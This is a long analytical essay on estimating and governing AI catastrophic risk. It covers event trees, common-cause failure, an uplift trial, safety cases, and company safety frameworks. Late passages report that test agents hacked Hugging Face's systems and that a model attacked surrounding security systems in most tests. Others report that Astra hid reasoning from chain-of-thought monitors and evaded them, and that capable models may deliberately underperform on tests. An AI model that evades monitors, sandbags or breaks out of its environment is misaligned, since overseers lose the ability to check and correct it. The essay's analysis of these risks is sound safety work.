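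Critics reply that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet have good safety records. The theory is also hard to test because coupling is difficult to measure. It is more useful as advice to designers, who can often add slack. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. It sent the faulty update to everyone at once because that type of update was meant to keep up with attackers. Afterwards it promised to release updates of that type in stages too.

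Leaving time between the stages of an update means that the last customers to receive it wait longer for protection. Stages help only if the fault appears while few machines have the update. Knight had installed its new software in stages over several days, but the fault did no damage until customers' orders arrived on 1 August.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. The researchers and maintainers had planned to publish the details with the patches, but *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026)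 reports that the details leaked first.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attacks to 17 October, four days before anyone could install a patch. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide after the patches were released. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, which gave them more time to respond.

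Arghire writes of "mass activity" soon after the patches came out. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, with no reports of mass exploitation. Both can be true if most of the activity was failed attacks and searches for vulnerable sites. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because intruders who plan to return have good reason to stay hidden.

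On that evidence, people working over several days kept up reasonably well with a serious threat. They might not have kept up with a worm as fast as Slammer. If someone had built one that exploited these flaws during the four days before the patches came out, it could have reached most vulnerable servers before their owners had a patch to install.

### Fast events and fast progress

"Speed" in the AI debate can also mean how quickly models improve, which is separate from how quickly an event unfolds. Knight's failure was fast even though the code its server ran had been out of use since 2003, and a new model can cause harm that takes decades to unfold.

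Rapid improvement makes tests and rules obsolete. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which models must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to foundation results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but tests that do can become obsolete in the same way, because once a model gets everything right, the test can't show whether its successor is more capable.

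Harm can spread much faster than legislators can pass laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not take effect until August 2025. Legislators can reduce this delay by leaving technical details to documents that are easier to revise, as the EU did with its Code of Practice.

Fast-moving events and rapid improvement in AI models need different remedies. An automatic stop can end a fast-moving event, but it won't update tests that rapid improvement has made outdated. Developers can deal with rapid improvement by setting capability thresholds before models reach them, and governments could also limit the pace of development.

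### Friction

Many harms have to pass through the physical world or institutions, and both are slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society gradually, because people and organisations take a long time to adapt, especially where safety is at stake. If they are right, many harms should be gradual too, giving people time to notice and correct them.

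This is convincing for the tax office that comes to depend on AI, since replacing its examiners would take years of budget decisions and retirements. It is only partly convincing for biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practice, and the police may notice the preparations, but after a release, friction also slows the response. If cases double every three days, they grow about 25-fold during a two-week delay, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year to reach the public. Such an outbreak would double about 30,000 times more slowly than the Slammer worm, but it could still spread faster than people could respond.

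Friction offers the least protection when everything happens inside computers. An AI agent can delete a database in seconds, and a large cyberattack can spread as quickly as the network allows. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy a terabyte of model weights in a little over two hours. Loss of control would probably involve both fast and slow steps. A system might copy itself or send commands quickly, but it would still need suitable hardware, money and perhaps human help. People who disagree about the danger often disagree about how long those needs would delay it.

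Friction can also decrease. Qiao and colleagues warn that building AI more deeply into business processes and critical systems may leave less time to intervene. For example, if a company lets an AI agent make payments without approval, each payment goes through a few hours sooner, which removes time when someone might have stopped a fraudulent one.

### Slow harms that are hard to reverse

Some harms go uncorrected even when people have years to respond. Each year's change may be small and have several possible causes, so just detecting the harm can take longer than the time available. Qiao and colleagues cite a Bank of Korea study which found that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs. The study couldn't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes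 in how firms hire. A government that waited for a clear answer might act only after many young people had missed the years when they would have learned a trade.

Going back also becomes harder without an obvious warning. Suppose the tax office once had 1,000 examiners, and each trained examiner can teach one newcomer in two years. If 500 remain when the office decides to go back, it can return to full strength in two years. With 125 left it needs six years, and with none it can't rebuild from its own staff at all. The last examiner's retirement wouldn't cause a sudden failure that could trigger an automatic stop.

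A slow harm can even look like an improvement. Qiao and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tool that could give them the answers. Those students did better during practice, but in an exam without the tool they scored about 17% lower than students who had never used AI. The loss didn't show while the tool was available, so anyone monitoring for this kind of harm has to test people without AI from time to time.

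## Estimating risk without waiting for accidents

People who can't stop a fast failure as it happens can usually still study it and prevent the next one. Commercial flying became safe largely this way. In 1954 two Comets, early British jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate thousands of flights, until the cabin burst. Cracks had spread from the corners of openings in the metal skin. Manufacturers changed their designs and began testing whole aircraft for fatigue. After decades of similar investigations, passengers are dozens of times less likely to die on a flight than they were around 1970.

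Other industries have had time to learn from accidents. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) points out that manufacturers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Society could tolerate the delay because each crash killed only a few people and everyone else could learn from it. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before the survivors learned what was wrong with their safeguards, and after a permanent loss of control nobody could apply the lesson. People therefore have to estimate the risk of such harms before the first accident.

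### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has gone through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95% confidence. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million clean trials. A single failure along the way raises the number to about 4.7 million.

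A developer can automatically run three million test conversations with a chatbot, but the tests have to resemble real use, and attackers don't choose their requests at random. If the tests leave out the one trick that works, they will find no failures, however many are run. For some harms, each trial is a year of the world's experience, so showing that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 years without one.

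Engineers faced this problem when they put software in charge of aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy that just met this standard would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and testers with 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years to see one failure. Fixing bugs during the tests doesn't help enough, because Butler and Finelli estimated from data on six real programs that testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove.

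Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. They also considered a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. With no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds next time is

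(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If a company had released ten models without a catastrophe, this formula would give a one-in-12 chance of a catastrophe with the next. That estimate is far too pessimistic for anyone who knows something else about the models, but it fairly reflects how little evidence the record alone provides.

Engineers can still measure reliability when the requirements are less extreme or the system is simple. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Faster computers also allow far more simulated testing. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accepted that simulation had helped, but noted that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that checks the test results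 are correct. AI developers also replace their models every few months, and the old model's clean record may not apply to the new one.

### Building an estimate from smaller failures

Nuclear engineers can't wait for enough meltdowns to estimate the risk from past cases, so they study smaller failures, such as pumps that don't start, and work out how these could combine to cause a meltdown. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the two usual methods. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts with the disaster and traces it back to the failures that could cause it.

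The table shows one path through an event tree for a person who asks a hosted model for help with a biological weapon. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | Invented figure | Expected number per year so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt | 10 a year | 10 |
| The model fails to refuse | 0.1 | 1 |
| A separate filter fails to block the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Staff fail to notice and close the account in time | 0.1 | 0.01 |
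| The attacker completes the remaining work | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The result is one successful attack in 10,000 years. The rate is low mainly because of the three safeguards in the middle. Each fails one time in ten, so if they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000.

But suppose one attempt in 20 disguises the request so well that the model, the filter and the staff all take it for ordinary research. On the other attempts, each safeguard fails independently about 5.3% of the time. Anyone who tests a safeguard separately will still find that it fails one time in ten, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.1. All three now fail together with probability

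0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^3 ≈ 0.05

which is 50 times higher than before. The estimate changes from one attack in 10,000 years to one in 200, although the test results for each safeguard are the same.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all of the nuclear plant's backup generators. Software has the same weakness. Butler and Finelli describe three programs, written by separate teams, that run once a second and vote on each answer. If each program gives one wrong answer in a million and their errors are independent, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.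 Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams' programs are likely to fail on the same ones.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would make the multiplied figure ten times smaller but hardly change the real risk. A check that fails for different reasons would reduce the risk much more. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers buy, and a cleverly worded prompt doesn't disguise an order.

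A fault tree can also reveal routes that the event tree left out. For example, an attacker could avoid all three safeguards by using stolen model weights. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights, and a 1% chance that a theft leads to a successful attack, this route adds 0.0001 attacks a year, doubling the original estimate. Ziosi and colleagues describe nine models of this general kind for cyberattacks, in which each step is estimated first without AI and then with it. They consider such modelling much less mature for AI than for nuclear power.

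### Near misses and capability tests

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A few weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which anyone in American aviation can report near misses.

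Public collections of AI incident reports include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. Ziosi and colleagues note that participation is voluntary and that the collections don't work well together. A company might hesitate to report that someone had got past its filters, because the report would interest both rivals and attackers.

Near misses let people check the early steps of an event tree. In the invented example, about one attempt a year should get past the model's refusal. If staff found 30 in a year, they would know long before an attack succeeded that the tree was wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) similarly recommends checking whether an analysis of rare disasters also gives the right rate for smaller, more common ones.

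People can draw the wrong lesson from near misses, though. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986. Those shuttles had returned safely, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable.

Developers can run capability tests, which measure what a model can do, without waiting for a near miss. For example, a model might have to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. But a high score doesn't give the probability of harm, which also depends on how many people would misuse the ability and whether anything would stop them. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that later users may have better tools, more computing time or more attempts than the testers did. Collman and colleagues therefore treat a test result as a lower limit on what a model can do. They add that a very capable model may deliberately do badly on a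 test, so low scores are least reliable for the models that people worry about most.

### A trial with 153 novices

Controlled trials come closer to measuring harm because they show what people achieve with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off.

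The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus employed in gene therapy. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

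| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Chance could easily have produced the difference between the groups. AI may still have helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

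So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also gave participants a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and it didn't require them to combine the separate tasks into one project.

The trial can't show what newer models would do. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a better model could remove those obstacles. Novices may also have become better at using AI since 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. If the 2025 models had helped a great deal, it would have been reasonable to expect stronger ones to help at least as much, but a small or absent effect in 2025 gives much less information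 about the models of December 2026.

### Asking experts

When there are no accidents to learn from and no suitable trial, risk estimates have to rely on expert judgment. Typically, a facilitator defines the question precisely, asks each expert separately for a range of answers with reasons, shows everyone the anonymous results, and asks again. Some facilitators also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

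The forecasts for Hong's trial show why that testing is worthwhile. On average, the forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they overestimated how well both groups would do. They erred towards alarm this time, but that doesn't mean experts always do. The trial's result could now serve as a test question for experts asked about newer models.

The way a facilitator combines experts' estimates can matter more than the estimates themselves. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of some catastrophe at one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million. Their ordinary average is about one in 300, almost entirely because of the highest estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is one in 10,000. A report that gave only one of these figures would hide the most important finding, that the experts disagree by a factor of 10,000.

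Experts also can't estimate the chance of something that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues, whose disaster scenarios were discussed earlier in connection with insurance, sort catastrophes into observed, imagined but not observed, and not yet imagined. Their procedure, "dark speculation", is meant to move events from the third group into the second. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a story about one catastrophe, including who does what and what might have prevented it. Underwriters assess the story and, at the same time, revise their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have already happened. The agency then combines all the estimates, publishes them with the story, and repeats the process with a new story.

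If underwriters estimated that a scenario had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, it would add $50 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who used only data from past disasters might leave out the whole amount.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the underwriters never see what would have happened, so nothing corrects their errors. The procedure also leaves out harms that build up slowly, and people who have worked through many scenarios may become too confident that they have covered everything. Vivid detail can also mislead them. In the 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it, even though it can't be. Using separate underwriters helps if they are less swayed by a vivid story than its writers are, but nobody has yet shown that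 they would be for AI.

### When the analysis is wrong

Every estimate so far depends on an argument, and arguments contain mistakes. Ord and colleagues offer a simple correction. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An analyst who reports a risk of one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the risk if the analysis is right. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is wrong, and that in that case the risk would be 1%. The full estimate is

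10^(−9) × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10^(−5)

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, so refining the original calculation achieves nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis for a particle collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40). With the same assumptions about mistakes, the corrected figure would still be one in 100,000.

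A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. Mistakes can lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test in the Pacific predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but their model ignored a reaction involving one kind of lithium. The bomb released 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

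The objection that a flawed analysis might just as well have overestimated the risk holds for an estimate near 50%, but not for one in a billion, where the true figure has almost no room to be lower. A harder problem is that nobody really knows what the risk would be if the analysis were wrong. The result in the example depends almost entirely on the assumed 1%, so replacing it with one in 1,000 makes the result ten times smaller.

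Adding a second, independent argument for safety helps more than refining the first. If the second argument also had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be one in a million, and the corrected risk would fall to about one in 90 million. This multiplication has the same weakness as the event tree, since two teams that rely on the same theory can make the same mistake.

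The correction matters less for AI than for particle colliders, because few people who study AI catastrophe put its probability near one in a billion. It would hardly change an estimate of 10%, but it matters for low estimates like the event tree's one in 10,000. If there is a 5% chance that this estimate is badly wrong, and the yearly risk would then be 1%, the corrected figure is about six in 10,000.

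### Do AI companies claim too much confidence?

Collman and colleagues published their essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the views are their own. They examined safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between December 2023 and March 2025. None included a way to estimate the total risk the company was creating, or a limit on the risk it would accept after its safeguards were in place.

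Collman and colleagues argue that the AI companies list the dangers they can foresee, test for those, and treat everything else as small enough to ignore. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues say that poor understanding of a danger isn't evidence that the risk is low. They also object that the companies didn't account for the chance that tests would miss a dangerous ability. They contrast the companies' approach with that of NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, and of oil companies, which investigate near misses partly to find risks that were not on their lists.

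The criticism that the frameworks lack estimates is largely fair, although some companies have since rewritten theirs. It is less clear that leaving out a number shows overconfidence, because a company might do so if it considers any number a guess. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected engineers who oppose assigning probabilities to software failures for this reason, fearing that people will fool themselves.

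But Collman and colleagues ask for numbers, even if they are guesses, because other people can then criticise the estimates. Littlewood and Strigini defend probabilities on similar grounds. They count it as a benefit of the method if an honest calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system before anyone uses it.

A developer can also use rough numbers to decide which improvements matter most, even when nobody trusts the overall estimate. In the event tree with disguised requests, perfecting the filter against ordinary requests would barely change the chance that all three safeguards fail, while halving the number of successful disguises would nearly halve it. Reducing successful disguises would still be the better improvement if they worked in one attempt in 100 instead of one in 20. Deciding whether to release the model is harder because it depends on the size of the risk, and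 one wrong assumption about independence changed that estimate 50-fold.

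## Requiring evidence of safety before development or release

When a risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of 50, what a company does by default matters a lot. An IT department normally keeps a service running unless someone finds a problem. Special controls for frontier AI reverse this default by barring a developer from taking particular steps, such as releasing a model or continuing to train it, until it has shown that they are safe enough.

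Since 1938, American drug makers have similarly had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Congress imposed this requirement after a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people in 1937. No law had required the company to test the medicine.

### The cost of each mistake

A developer can go ahead with a dangerous system or hold back a safe one. Suppose that going ahead wrongly costs H, holding back wrongly costs B, and the chance that the system is dangerous is p. Going ahead has the lower expected cost if p × H is less than (1 − p) × B, which is the same as

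p < B / (B + H)

If reversing a faulty update to a hotel's booking website would cost $100,000 and delaying a good one would cost $1 million in lost sales, the hotel should install the update unless the chance of a fault is above 91%. If a dangerous frontier model would do $500 billion of damage and delaying a safe one would cost $5 billion, the developer should go ahead only if the chance of danger is below about 1%. The same formula makes going ahead the sensible default for the website and waiting the sensible default for the model.

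The formula also shows how good the evidence has to be. If the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, a clean test result brings this below 1% only if the test catches more than 91% of dangerous models, assuming it never flags a safe one. A weaker test could still be worth running, but passing it wouldn't justify release.

People easily overlook the harm done by holding back a product, because nobody can point to the patient whom an unreleased drug would have saved. In cybersecurity, holding back an AI model can itself reduce security, because researchers can use such models to find flaws, as they did with the PHP flaws in October. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities of its model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that this would prevent some agencies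 and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's cybersecurity rules show how a developer can put the reversed default into practice. OpenAI begins with a threat model, a description of who could cause a severe harm and how. It then sets capability thresholds at the points where a model would make that harm much more likely. The higher of its two thresholds refers to zero-days, flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched.

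| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| What OpenAI fears | Many more attacks of the existing kinds | A catastrophe caused by one actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
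| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

The developer then tests the model, and needs to leave a margin because tests show only the least a model can do. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can score 80 on some test. If better tools could add 10 points to the testers' score, and further training might add another 10 before the next test, the developer should act at 60. OpenAI has used a looser margin. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company had begun to assume new models could reach High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened controls on Astra in August 2026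 because it could not rule out the Critical level.

Confirming the level took about three more weeks. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web page code. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of it. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

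In OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting round a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone wouldn't stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's other safeguards include filters that look for misuse across several conversations and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

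Finally, someone has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient, and someone with authority has to decide whether they are. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

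### Why the duties begin before release

A safety check at release comes too late for a model that can break into well-defended systems, because someone could steal the weights before then. The model may also do harm during training. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts tasks and the software rewards success. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other tools, so the model is already acting on real computers.

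In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models behind the agents were for internal use at the time, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have helped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models becomes riskier as they improve. OpenAI had been monitoring the training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. It extended the monitoring and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

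Legal requirements cover internal models less fully than released ones. OpenAI wrote its governance framework for the Californian and European rules. The assessments it describes apply to the models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, to address the risk that a model evades human oversight.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do, and risk thresholds by how likely and how severe a harm would be. A model with the same capabilities poses more risk if more people try to misuse it, if its weights are public, or if the software it could attack is out of date. Developers prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model in a laboratory but can't test the conditions in which it will be used. But there is no obvious level at which to set a capability threshold until someone has decided how much risk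 is acceptable.

Regulators of other dangerous industries have made that decision in numbers:

| Risk | Highest tolerable or target rate |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker in a British industry | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public living near a British industrial site | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| An accident at a British site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Severe damage to the core of an American nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year |
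| A failure that would destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

An operator that meets the British limits must still keep reducing the risk until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, presses for improvements until the risk falls to around one death per million people a year.

Limits on the risk to individuals are a poor guide to catastrophes. If an event that would kill everyone had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, no single person would face more risk than Britain tolerates for someone living near a factory. But over a century, humanity would have a 1% chance of extinction. The limit for accidents that kill 50 people is more relevant. If the tolerable rate falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 5,000 people must happen less than once in 500,000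 years. The hypothetical event tree for biological weapons gave one attack in 10,000 years, which would be 50 times too often for an attack of that size. Dutch planners have used a stricter rule, in which the tolerable rate falls with the square of the number of deaths. It would allow one such accident in 50 million years.

Nobody can confirm a figure like that for an AI model, but a developer can still use a risk threshold to work out how strong its safeguards should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection that has to rise with it. In the event tree, an attacker who got past the three safeguards had a 1% chance of finishing the work. If a better model raised that to 10%, the developer would have to cut the safeguards' joint failure rate from one in 1,000 to one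 in 10,000 to keep the risk the same.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of company safety policies of this kind in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the idea, explains that one aim was to make companies build safeguards urgently. If a company would have to stop training when its model reached a certain level of ability, its staff would have a strong reason to finish the safeguards before then. This works only if the staff believe the company would stop.

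Anthropic's policy has moved away from that design. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) replaced it with a third version in February. A revision took effect in July, and this version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. Anthropic's own plans rely on a "roadmap" of safety goals and on published risk reports, with a procedure for outside review.

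GovAI, a research organisation, concluded in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Both points are reasonable, though the new policy constrains Anthropic less than the old one would have if the company had kept to it.

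Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old roadmap goals, gives some idea of how the new approach works. Anthropic set out to build an automated system for finding tricks that defeat its biological weapons filters, and finished it three months early. The system equalled or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two instead of weeks or months. But the company postponed part of its work on isolated computer networks by four and a half months, and in October it retired a goal on checking that its models follow its published principles. Outsiders can see all of this, which is an advantage over a policy that changes without notice, but they can't do much about it.

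Google DeepMind has stayed closer to the original design. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. According to Google DeepMind (2025), staff review a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, and before large-scale internal use of models for advanced AI research. The current version of the framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, adds "tracked" capability levels in certain areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes these levels and a tougher security standard, but finds the new section on governance thin.

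Under the EU's Code of Practice, each company defines its own risk tiers. It must describe them by what its models can do, and may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the current model has reached, so that the company has to think ahead. The company must leave a safety margin and go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code therefore shifts the burden of proof to the company for the whole life of a model, but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

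### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that the argument must be defensible and applies only in a particular context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urges governments to encourage AI companies to produce safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with any future regulation.

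At the top of a safety case is a single claim. For a model like Astra, the claim might be that offering it to paying users for six months will keep the chance of a severe cyberattack below a stated limit. The writers divide this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence:

- Attackers can't get enough help from the model. The evidence would include tests of its refusals and filters.
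- The model won't attack anyone on its own. The evidence would include its behaviour when a test gave it the opportunity.
- Nobody can steal the weights. The evidence would include attempts by hired experts to do so.

The writers must also list their assumptions. If the argument depends on all three claims, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86%. A reader who finds each part convincing may therefore be too confident in the conclusion.

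Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that developers typically use. The simplest is that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability). OpenAI can't argue that Astra is unable to hack, but it can argue that Astra is unlikely to try (alignment), or that other safeguards would stop an attempt (control).

OpenAI's evidence for alignment comes partly from a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Models received extremely hard hacking tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The evidence for control is more mixed. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating details in its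 chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. This also weakens the evidence for alignment, because a model that can hide its reasoning can hide that it has recognised a test.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out what the company would like to require before its staff continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of ability.

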